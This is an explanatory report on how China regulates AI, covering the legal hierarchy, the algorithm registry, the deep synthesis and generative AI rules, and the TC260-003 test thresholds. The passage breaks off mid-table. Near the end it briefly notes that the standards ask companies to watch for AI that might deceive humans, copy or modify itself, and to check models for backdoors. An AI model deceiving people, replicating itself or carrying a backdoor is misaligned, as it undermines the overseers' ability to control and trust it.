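# China's move from separate AI rules to a comprehensive AI law

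## How China makes rules for AI

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through separate rules, each written for one technology or kind of service. According to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, the main ones cover recommendation algorithms (2022), deep synthesis (2023), generative AI (2023) and facial recognition (2025). Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Several of these rules require companies to file details of their algorithms or models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that wrote most of the rules.

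China has no national law devoted to AI. In May 2026 the State Council, the country's cabinet, said it would speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that officials repeated the promise on 3 November and that China still had no such law on 4 November.

A national AI law could replace the existing rules, merge them into a single text, or keep them in force under it. Beijing has not yet decided which, and the choice depends partly on what each kind of Chinese rule can do.

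### The ranks of rules

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) governs how laws are made and how different kinds of legal rules rank. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which only the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee can pass. The full congress meets once a year and reserves for itself the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee passes most other laws between those sessions and would probably pass an AI law.

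The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws. The local regulations of provinces and cities and the rules of individual ministries both rank below administrative regulations. Two further statutes, both from the NPC Standing Committee, determine what each rank can do to a company. The *中华人民共和国行政许可法（2019修订）* (2019), or Administrative Licensing Law, governs licences, and the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) governs punishments by government agencies.

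| Type of rule | Who issues it | Can it create a licence? | What penalties can it create on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Any, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, where no law exists | Any except loss of personal freedom |
| Local regulation | People's congresses of provinces and larger cities, and their standing committees | Yes, where no law or administrative regulation exists | Any except loss of personal freedom and loss of a business licence |
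| Department rule | One or more ministries or agencies | No | Warnings, circulated criticism and limited fines, where no law or administrative regulation exists |
| National standard | The national standardisation authority | No | None |

National standards are technical documents with no rank under the Legislation Law, but they can still bind companies. For example, a mandatory standard accompanies the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Together, according to Chambers, they require both visible and hidden labels.

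When two texts of different rank conflict, the higher one applies in principle. Department rules have equal rank, each within its agency's field, and the State Council decides if two of them conflict on the same matter. If a department rule conflicts with a local regulation and it is unclear which applies, the State Council can choose the local regulation on its own, but it needs a ruling from the Standing Committee to choose the department rule. A ministry therefore cannot assume that its rule will override a provincial congress's regulation.

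### What a department rule may not do

The main AI rules are department rules, which rank low in the legal hierarchy. A ministry may issue such a rule only to carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, the ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their obligations or expand its own powers. If a matter falls under several ministries, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or issue a rule together.

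Government bodies often issue AI rules jointly. Seven of them, including the CAC and the Ministry of Education, issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, according to *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article in the newspaper of China's prosecutors. The measures' low legal rank limits their use in court. The lawyer Zeng Lin explains in the article that judges can draw on them when reasoning about industry standards or a developer's duty of care, but cannot use them as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or who has infringed it.

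Where no law or administrative regulation covers the conduct, a department rule can create only warnings, circulated criticism and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. The State Council's 2021 notice on applying the penalties law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知*, now sets the ordinary maximum at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars), and the fine may not exceed what a law or administrative regulation imposes for similar conduct. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan where the violation involves people's life and health or financial safety and has caused harm. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval.

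These sums are trivial for a large technology company. The State Council also treats such fines as temporary. If a ministry wants to keep a fine for longer and thinks it needs a stronger legal basis, it must ask for a law or an administrative regulation. A ministry cannot confiscate a company's earnings or order it to close under the ministry's own rule.

A department rule can get around this limit where a law already punishes the conduct. The rule may then spell out the details, provided it stays within the acts, types of penalty and penalty ranges that the law sets. Drafters at the CAC therefore have a strong reason to tie new duties to an existing statute, such as the Cybersecurity Law, so that they can use its penalties.

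The rules for creating licences are stricter still. The Administrative Licensing Law defines a licence as permission to carry on a specific activity, which an agency gives after examining an application. A law can create a licence, and so can an administrative regulation where no law exists. The State Council can also create one by decision when necessary, but unless the licence is temporary, the Council must then issue an administrative regulation or propose a law. Provincial governments can create temporary licences that last up to a year.

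Ministries are not on the list, and Article 17 bars any document not on it from creating a licence. A ministry may fill in the details of a licence that a higher rule has created, but it may not add a new licence or conditions that conflict with the higher rule. A provincial government can create a licence for a year, while a national ministry cannot create one at all. AI filing duties rest on department rules, which ministries issue, so a filing that worked like a licence in practice would raise the question of whether ministries had the power to impose it.

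The State Council is mainly responsible for checking department rules. Ministries must report each new rule to it within 30 days, and it can change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate. Under Article 110 of the Legislation Law, citizens and companies can ask the NPC Standing Committee's staff to review administrative and local regulations, but not department rules.

### Three agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI companies because it drafts rules, runs the filing systems and leads campaigns against unlawful online content. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace affairs, which gives it more political weight than its position in the government alone would give it.

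The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the State Council's planning ministry. Each March it submits the annual economic plan to the NPC, as in its *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). It was one of the seven bodies that issued the generative AI measures, and it approaches AI as a matter of industry and growth. At a mid-2026 briefing on the economy, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi promised to speed up work on an AI law and gave figures on the growth of AI businesses and computing capacity, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

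The Ministry of Justice writes no AI rules, but a national AI law would have to pass its review. As the State Council's legal department, it prepares the cabinet's yearly legislative plan and reviews drafts from other ministries. It can also lead the drafting of important texts, as it did with the arbitration law. Vice-minister Wu Zeng said in May 2026 that the State Council had sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee in 2021–2025 and had made or revised administrative regulations 165 times, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

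### How a bill becomes law

Most government bills begin in a ministry, which studies the problem, consults other agencies and writes a draft. Under Article 57 of the Legislation Law, a committee or office of the NPC may instead organise the drafting of laws of a "comprehensive or fundamental nature". Drafters may also invite experts to take part or commission a research institution to write the text. Caixin's headline on the November promise also uses the words "fundamental" and "comprehensive". This may only be official style, but it leaves some doubt about who would draft an AI law.

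A ministry's draft then goes to the Ministry of Justice. At this stage, government bills follow a path similar to the written procedure for administrative regulations. Under that procedure, the drafting ministry submits its text with an explanation and a record of other parties' objections. The Justice Ministry revises the text and reports to the State Council on the main issues. If the State Council approves a bill, it submits it to the NPC Standing Committee and explains why the law is necessary and how the drafters dealt with major disagreements.

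The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's leadership, decides whether to put the bill on the agenda, and it can advise the State Council to rework a bill that has serious problems. After that a bill normally goes through three readings at separate meetings:

- At the first reading, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in groups.
- At the second, members hear a report from the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee on its revisions and on the main issues.
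- At the third, they hear that committee's report on the results of its deliberation and discuss the revised draft. A vote normally follows, and the bill needs a majority of all members of the Standing Committee.

The draft is open to public comment for at least 30 days unless the chairpersons decide otherwise. Two readings are enough if the parties broadly agree. One is enough in an emergency, or for a narrow bill or an amendment on which they agree. An AI law that covers data, copyright, security and industry seems unlikely to qualify for either shorter process. If serious disagreement delays a bill for two years, the chairpersons may end its consideration. The president signs the finished law.

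A law may still need supporting rules after it is adopted. If it requires an agency to write them, the agency has one year from the date the law takes effect, unless the law sets another deadline.

An administrative regulation has a shorter route, because it ends at the State Council with the premier's signature. Since 1 July 2026, the government has also had a fast track for regulations that are urgent, narrow in scope and free of major disagreement. A Justice Ministry official gave these conditions to Zhang (2026), writing for the *People's Daily*, and Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) lists the same ones. A regulation on AI as a whole would probably be too broad to qualify.

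A department rule needs only approval at a ministry's own meeting and the signature of the ministry's head, or of several heads if the rule is joint. This is a large part of why China could issue a new AI rule almost every year while a statute was still being studied.

### What a place in a yearly plan means

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a legislative work plan every year. Both released their 2026 plans on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The State Council (2026) issued its plan as a circular of its General Office. The plan in effect instructs government departments to work on the listed projects under the supervision of the Ministry of Justice. It gives companies no new rights or duties.

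The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) divides legislative projects into three classes. Fifteen bills were already under consideration, and three of those had passed by the time the plan came out. Another 19 were due for a first reading. The remaining projects, including AI, are preparatory. The agencies concerned are to press on with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow". A preparatory project therefore has no set date for review and may not have a finished draft.

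Projects in the upper two classes can move quickly. On 26 June 2026 the Standing Committee adopted a revised trademark law, one of the 15, and amendments to the law on accountants, one of the 19, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026).

The two plans do not list exactly the same bills. The State Council's list omitted the trademark law, as National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) noted, probably because the government had already handed the bill over. Bills can also be added to the plans. The chairpersons approved the Standing Committee's plan in December 2025 and changed it in April 2026, and it leaves room for other bills that the party leadership's decisions call for. An AI law is not in the first two classes, so one is unlikely in 2026 but still possible.

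### What "sector-specific" means

Most of China's main AI rules apply to a technology, such as facial recognition, or to a kind of service, such as a chatbot open to the public. The provider's industry makes little difference, although English-language writing often calls the rules "sector-specific". A typical example is the draft rules on human-like AI companions that the CAC published in December 2025, which cover products that imitate a human personality and engage the public emotionally, whoever sells them.

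The Chinese wording may have contributed to the confusion. Zhong describes a move from making rules *fen lingyu* to comprehensive legislation, and *lingyu* can mean a field, a domain or a sector. "Field by field" is closer to the facts. In the same article, the legal scholar Wu Xuan describes the approach as small, quick steps, in which agencies use department rules and lesser documents to solve problems one setting at a time.

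China's rules for specific AI technologies overlap more than rules for specific industries would. For example, a video app that recommends clips and lets users generate them can fall under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI at once.

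## 2021–2022: the recommendation algorithm rules and the first filing system

China's first binding rule devoted to algorithms, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued it jointly with the police ministry, the ministry for industry and information technology, and the market regulator, which handles competition and consumer protection. The Provisions are a department rule and do not use the term "artificial intelligence", but they created the algorithm registry, which later AI rules also use.

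### What prompted the rules

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the Provisions to a dispute over a news app. By 2016 Jinri Toutiao, or "Today's Headlines", was the most popular news app in China. Its owner, ByteDance, which later created TikTok, used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. Until then the Communist Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company should not try to instil values in its users, and rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

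Pressure on the company grew over the next 16 months. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, over vulgar content, "information cocoons" and copyright. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

These penalties applied only to single companies. A general CAC rule on online content followed in December 2019, but it dealt with algorithms only in passing. A year later the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet matters that needed legislation by 2025. The CAC published a draft of the Provisions on 27 August 2021.

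By then the debate had also turned to how algorithms treated workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery. Meituan and Ele.me controlled 98 percent of that market, and their algorithms set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights to meet them. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms not to apply "the strictest algorithm" to couriers, and the draft Provisions a month later included a clause on workers. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the clause was included because of the article.

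The market regulator joined the CAC only for the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. The final version also dropped the draft's wording that barred companies from attaching "discriminatory or biased" tags to users.

### What the Provisions cover

Article 2 names five types of algorithm that companies use to provide information to users:

- generation and synthesis, such as a tool that writes text or makes images
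- personalised recommendation, such as a feed of short videos
- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics
- search and filtering, such as a search engine or a system that screens out banned content
- dispatch and decision-making, such as a program that assigns orders to couriers

The list is open-ended. It ends with "and other such" technologies in the full text, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The Provisions classify algorithms by what they do, so they cover a simple formula that ranks topics by popularity as well as a neural network. The list included generative tools from the start, almost a year before ChatGPT was released.

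Article 17, best known as a right to switch recommendations off, lets companies choose how to comply. They must offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn the recommendation service off. If a user turns it off, the company must stop providing it at once. An app can therefore comply while still ranking its feed by algorithm, as long as the ranking ignores users' personal characteristics. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags used to target them. A company whose algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests must give an explanation. Article 16 also requires companies to tell users about the recommendation service and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms.

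Other duties protect particular groups but are broadly worded. Sellers may not use algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or terms based on a customer's preferences or buying habits, but the Provisions do not define "unreasonable". A platform that dispatches workers must protect their rights to pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set their orders, pay and hours. Services for minors must offer a mode suited to them. These services may not push content that could lead children to copy dangerous acts, and may not draw children into online addiction. Services for older people must take account of needs such as medical treatment and travel, and watch for fraud.

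Most of the remaining duties concern content. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". They must set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and must show material with approved values on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Article 14, however, forbids companies to manipulate trending lists or search results to influence public opinion. The two duties are compatible only if promoting approved values does not count as manipulation, which leaves much to the regulator's judgement.

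The Provisions set their own penalties for some breaches, including those of the duties on user choice, notice, complaints and filing. Regulators first warn the company or circulate a notice criticizing it, and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum is the highest fine a department rule can normally set. Such a rule cannot create suspension of updates as a penalty, so regulators presumably have to treat the suspension as a corrective order or find a basis for it in a higher law.

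The duties on pricing, workers, minors, older people and competition, which responded most directly to public anger, carry no penalty of their own. Article 32 leaves the punishment of breaches to other laws and rules.

Some companies did respond. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan wrote in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not measure whether couriers were better off, and noted anecdotal evidence that the work was still gruelling.

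The Provisions remain in force. The law firm Han Kun's April guide, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lists them first among China's AI rules. The Internet Society of China, an industry body, added a standard on how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), which took effect in December 2025.

### How algorithm filing works

China has long required companies and individuals to file information with the government on matters ranging from construction projects to the colour of a car. This filing, called *beian*, ordinarily creates a record without granting permission. According to Sheehan, the earliest public call for an algorithm registry seems to have come in 2016 from the legal scholar Liu Deliang. After a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, Liu argued that nobody outside the company could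 tell whether it had altered search results for money. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, although China's registry covers private companies instead.

The Provisions require filing only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means services that can shape what people think or move them to act together. The Provisions do not define the phrase, although the CAC had already used it in a 2018 document on security assessments. Many companies were unsure whether it applied to them, and the first filings included an app that recommends parenting tips. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the public. Services that must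 file also have a separate duty to carry out a security assessment.

Filing follows a fixed timetable:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company submits its information through the CAC's online system.
2. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why.
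3. The company displays the number in a clear place on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. If any of the information changes, the company updates it within 10 working days. If the service closes, the company cancels the filing within 20 working days.

A company that does not file, or does not display its filing number, faces the warnings and fines described above. If a company obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials, the CAC withdraws the filing and issues a warning or circulated criticism. In serious cases, it also suspends updates and imposes a fine in the same range. The CAC also cancels the filing of a company whose business licence is revoked or website is shut down as punishment for serious violations.

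Shenzhen has also offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. That maximum is ten times the largest fine for not filing.

On this timetable a company could lawfully run a service for about 40 working days, or eight weeks, before it had a number. The label "pre-market approval", which Pi and colleagues apply to the Chinese system, fits the separate review of large generative models better than it fits algorithm filing. They themselves describe the review of an ordinary algorithm as a procedural check, and the Provisions require only that the materials be complete for a filing to be accepted.

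The Provisions let a company file after launch, but some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that companies could lose their place in Chinese app stores if they failed to register. A company that depends on an app store may therefore have to file before launch. The timing matters legally because a department rule cannot create a licence.

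### What companies submit and what the public sees

Article 24 requires the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The CAC's online form requires much more. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found this in screenshots from the user manual, which the CAC had put on the registry's website. One screen had fields for the name and source of every open-source and self-built data set behind the model, and for whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information.

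Companies must also name the employee responsible for the algorithm and prove that this person works for them. Toutiao had made it hard for the party to hold any individual responsible for a story. The requirement partly addresses this by giving the party a named person to hold responsible for the algorithm.

| Information | Does the CAC receive it? | Does the CAC publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the company, algorithm and app; type, main purpose and filing number | Yes | Yes |
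| Plain-language account of how the algorithm works | Yes | Yes, in very general terms |
| Names and sources of training data sets | Yes | Sometimes in outline |
| Description of the model's architecture and logic | Yes | No |
| Monthly active users and measures to protect young people | Yes | No |
| Identity documents of the person responsible | Yes | No |
| Security self-assessment report | Yes | No |
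| Source code or direct access to the algorithm | No sign of it | No |

The self-assessment report is the most substantial document in a filing. Sheehan and Du could not tell what it had to contain, or even how the CAC defined security. Pi and colleagues later obtained seven official templates, one for each type of algorithm in the online system. All seven include questions about how the company reduces risks and protects users' rights. The templates for recommendation, search and ranking algorithms also cover the diversity of content, and the one for dispatch algorithms covers how the company evaluates the algorithm's decisions. Only the two templates for generative AI require a section on data security. The completed reports remain with the CAC.

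### What researchers learned from the registry

The CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with short answers under six headings. Sheehan and Du found almost no meaningful detail in them. The social media platform Weibo, for example, disclosed little more than an outsider could have guessed. It said it compiles its list of hot searches by adding up how often people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplying the total by a rate of interaction.

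Individual entries still contain little information, but thousands of them together describe an industry. Pi and colleagues studied 17 Chinese policy documents, templates and manuals, and analysed the entries that the CAC had published. This was laborious because the CAC releases entries in batches as Word files and offers no way to search them. They counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other entities as of November 2025, the latest count available for the algorithm registry. The count covers published filings, and some of those services may have closed since.

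About 87 percent of the entries concern generative AI, with 67.3 percent covering services for end users and 20 percent covering technical support for other companies. The remaining entries, about 740, cover the recommendation, search, ranking, filtering and dispatch algorithms that had prompted the rules.

The lists grew quickly after mid-2023. According to the South China Morning Post, the first list of deep synthesis algorithms, in June 2023, had 41 entries. The lists in February, April, June and August 2024 had 266, 394, 492 and 487.

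Three quarters of the entities had filed a single algorithm. The five with the most filings were Tencent with 33, ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a former Microsoft research project, with 14. Together they made less than 2 percent of the filings in the registry. The number of filings is a poor guide to a company's importance. DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had filed only twice. Its first entry appeared seven months earlier, in June 2024, so an attentive reader of the lists could have noticed the company early.

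Other published totals measure different things. *China's AI Landscape*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and described the registry as several data sets, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) organises by type of service. Generative AI services also have their own filing, with lower totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The two filings remain separate duties, as the lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) told companies in August 2026 in *企业AI备案了吗？*.

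The CAC publishes only the filings it accepts, so outsiders cannot tell how many it rejects. Pi and colleagues also could not observe how officials check what companies submit, or whether they check it at all.

Britain's register is almost the reverse of China's. It covers algorithms used in government and held only about 80 records in 2025. Anyone can search its detailed descriptions of each tool, but no regulator reviews the entries.

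### Does filing let the state inspect algorithms?

Companies upload descriptions of their algorithms, lists of data and a self-assessment report to the registry. Officials can read what a company has written about its algorithm, but they cannot run the algorithm or test whether the description is true. When the registry opened, some observers thought it gave the Chinese government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, but Sheehan and Du found no evidence of this.

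The state's power to inspect comes from Article 28 of the Provisions, under which the CAC and other agencies carry out security assessments and inspections of recommendation services. Companies must keep network logs and give the "necessary" technical and data support. Article 28 applies to every recommendation service, including those that do not have to file. Article 29 requires officials to keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn, so the drafters evidently expected inspectors to see more than the published summaries. The Provisions do not specify whether "support" includes handing over source code. A company that refuses to cooperate faces only the penalties that other laws and rules provide.

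Filing can still lead to an inspection, because it tells regulators which algorithms exist and who is responsible for them. In 2021, the CAC and eight other party and government bodies issued guidance calling for severe punishment of violations that officials find through filing work. If a company's app behaves differently from its filing, the CAC has a reason to question the company.

It is less clear how much of the answers officials could understand, at least at first. The *Wall Street Journal* described a meeting in which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Sheehan and Du considered the registry a starting point that could show the CAC what it did not know and give it a basis for demanding more. Regulators did demand more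 for generative AI from 2023, and Sheehan reports that they did not accept a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe.

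## 2022–2024: deep synthesis, generative AI and a second filing system

Two more department rules extended this system to AI-generated content. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services took effect on 10 January 2023, and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Both require companies to file with the algorithm registry created in 2022. Regulators also used the Interim Measures to create a separate, more demanding filing that requires a company to test its model on well over a thousand questions.

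### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The CAC approved the Deep Synthesis Provisions on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and issued them with the police and industry ministries. The provisions cover much more than deepfakes. In the official Chinese text, the definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue, changes to the style of a text, voice conversion, music, face swapping, image enhancement and digital humans. Public chatbots therefore fell under the provisions from the day they took effect.

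The Provisions give duties to four groups:

- Providers offer the service to users. They must verify users' identities before letting them publish, check what users enter and what the system produces, keep logs, and refute false information that people spread with the service.
- Technical supporters supply the technology to providers. Like providers, they must protect training data and regularly review their algorithms.
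- Users may not make or spread fake news with the service. Nobody may remove or hide the required labels.
- App stores must check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing. They must act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them.

The duty on app stores probably explains why some of them ask for a filing number before they list an app.

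Companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices have extra duties. They must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. They must also assess the security of these tools and of tools that generate objects or scenes touching on national security or the national image.

Providers must add a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything their service generates. They must also add a conspicuous label where the content could mislead the public. Examples in the Provisions include text that imitates a human writer, synthetic voices, altered faces and realistic virtual scenes. Further rules on labelling followed in 2025.

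Article 19 requires providers to file under the 2022 algorithm rules if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Technical supporters must file "with reference to" the same requirement. The English translation in the AI policy archive AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), omits the reference to the 2022 rules, so readers could mistake the Article 19 filing for a new kind. Han Kun's April guide also applies the public-opinion test to technical supporters, although Article 19 states it only for providers. The duty on technical supporters explains why a fifth of the registry entries that Pi and colleagues counted cover support for other companies.

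The Provisions create no fines. Regulators punish violations under existing laws and administrative regulations. If they find a major security risk, they can also require a company to suspend updates, new user accounts or other services.

### The Interim Measures and their draft

The draft of the Interim Measures appeared on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The public had until 10 May to comment (Sun and Zeng, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*), and the government adopted the final text on 10 July.

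The Measures apply to services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The academics Zou and Zhang say the Measures mainly address the safety of content in services open to the public. The definition of a provider in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. If an app uses such a model, both the app's operator and the model's supplier can be providers.

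Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless the law allows otherwise. If they find illegal output, they must stop it, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report to the regulator. They must also act against users who break the law. During inspections, they must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. If a service based outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

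Article 9 also makes providers responsible as producers of online content, a heavier burden than a platform usually carries for its users' posts. Zhong quotes the law professor Pan Jingui, who argues that platforms could once call themselves neutral because they had little control over how people used their technology. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data, design the model and filter the output. In Zhong's example, prosecutors in Shanghai discovered a model in August 2025 that drew soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes when users asked.

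The final text was much easier to comply with than the draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

| Matter | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Apparently covered | Exempt if there is no service to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
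| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure it | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people; no mention of launch |
| Illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Retrain or take similar steps, with no deadline, and report to the regulator |
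| Users' real identities | Providers must check them | No requirement |
| Profiling users from what they enter | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines under the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

No language model developer could have guaranteed that every answer was true, so the draft's accuracy rule would have been close to a ban if regulators had applied it literally. The other changes mattered less because the Deep Synthesis Provisions already required identity checks before users could publish, and the draft's fines were small. The final text leaves fines to higher laws. Where those laws have no penalty, regulators can issue warnings or circulated criticism and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

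The draft left unclear whether it covered all research and development. The translation by Huang and colleagues reads that way, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The final text exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop and use generative AI, as long as they do not offer it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model without filing it under the Measures, while a small company must consider filing a simple public chatbot. The exemption also covers a bank that gives a chatbot only to its staff and a company that serves only users abroad. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

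### How one clause led to another filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a single sentence, requires providers whose services can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and to complete algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. It does not mention a separate filing for models or services, and it sets no pass mark, deadline for regulators or grounds for refusal.

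Regulators based the generative AI service filing on the duty to carry out a security assessment. A national cybersecurity standards committee supplied much of the detail in a technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. According to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), companies that file should carry out the assessment described in its final chapter and submit the report. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, describes the document as setting the standard for the Article 17 assessment. The CAC published a notice of filed services on 2 April 2024 and has kept adding to the list.

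The Interim Measures do not mention application registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) defines it in its notices as a procedure for an application or function that directly calls a filed model "through an API or other means". Local CAC offices handle these registrations, while the national CAC completes service filings. Companies apply for both through their local office.

### What a model has to pass

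TC260-003 lists 31 risks that companies must look for in training data and in the model's output. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

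The document then sets these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" information |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
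| Answers to questions designed to expose the risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Companies draw the questions from banks they build themselves. The bank for exposing risks should hold at least 2,000 questions, and the two refusal banks at least 500 each. The company checks the answers to the risk questions with human reviewers, keywords and a classification model, which is software trained to recognise risky content. The 90 percent mark applies to each check.

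A model can therefore pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, but it may refuse only 15 of the 300 questions it should answer. Those 300 include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A company has to train its model to give answers the authorities accept, because a model that refuses every question about politics would fail.

The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it runs the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. Failing one requirement does not automatically disqualify a filing. The company can mark the requirement as unmet and explain what it has done instead or how it plans to comply. It then reports that it has "partially met" the requirements, and TC260-003 does not specify whether regulators should accept that.

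Under the document, companies should also watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The 31 risks do not explicitly include these dangers, and no test measures them. The pass marks mainly concern content and individual rights.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, although according to its introduction it supports "filing and registration management". In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the main requirements still include the 90 percent pass mark for answers and the 5 percent limit for data sources. The other pass marks, the sample sizes and the question banks moved to an appendix "for reference", with nearly the same numbers. The question banks must now cover every language and medium the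 service supports. New requirements include checking models for backdoors and updating models that run on users' devices.

Companies that must pass these tests helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and iFlytek worked on both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the national standard. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

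### Three procedures

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
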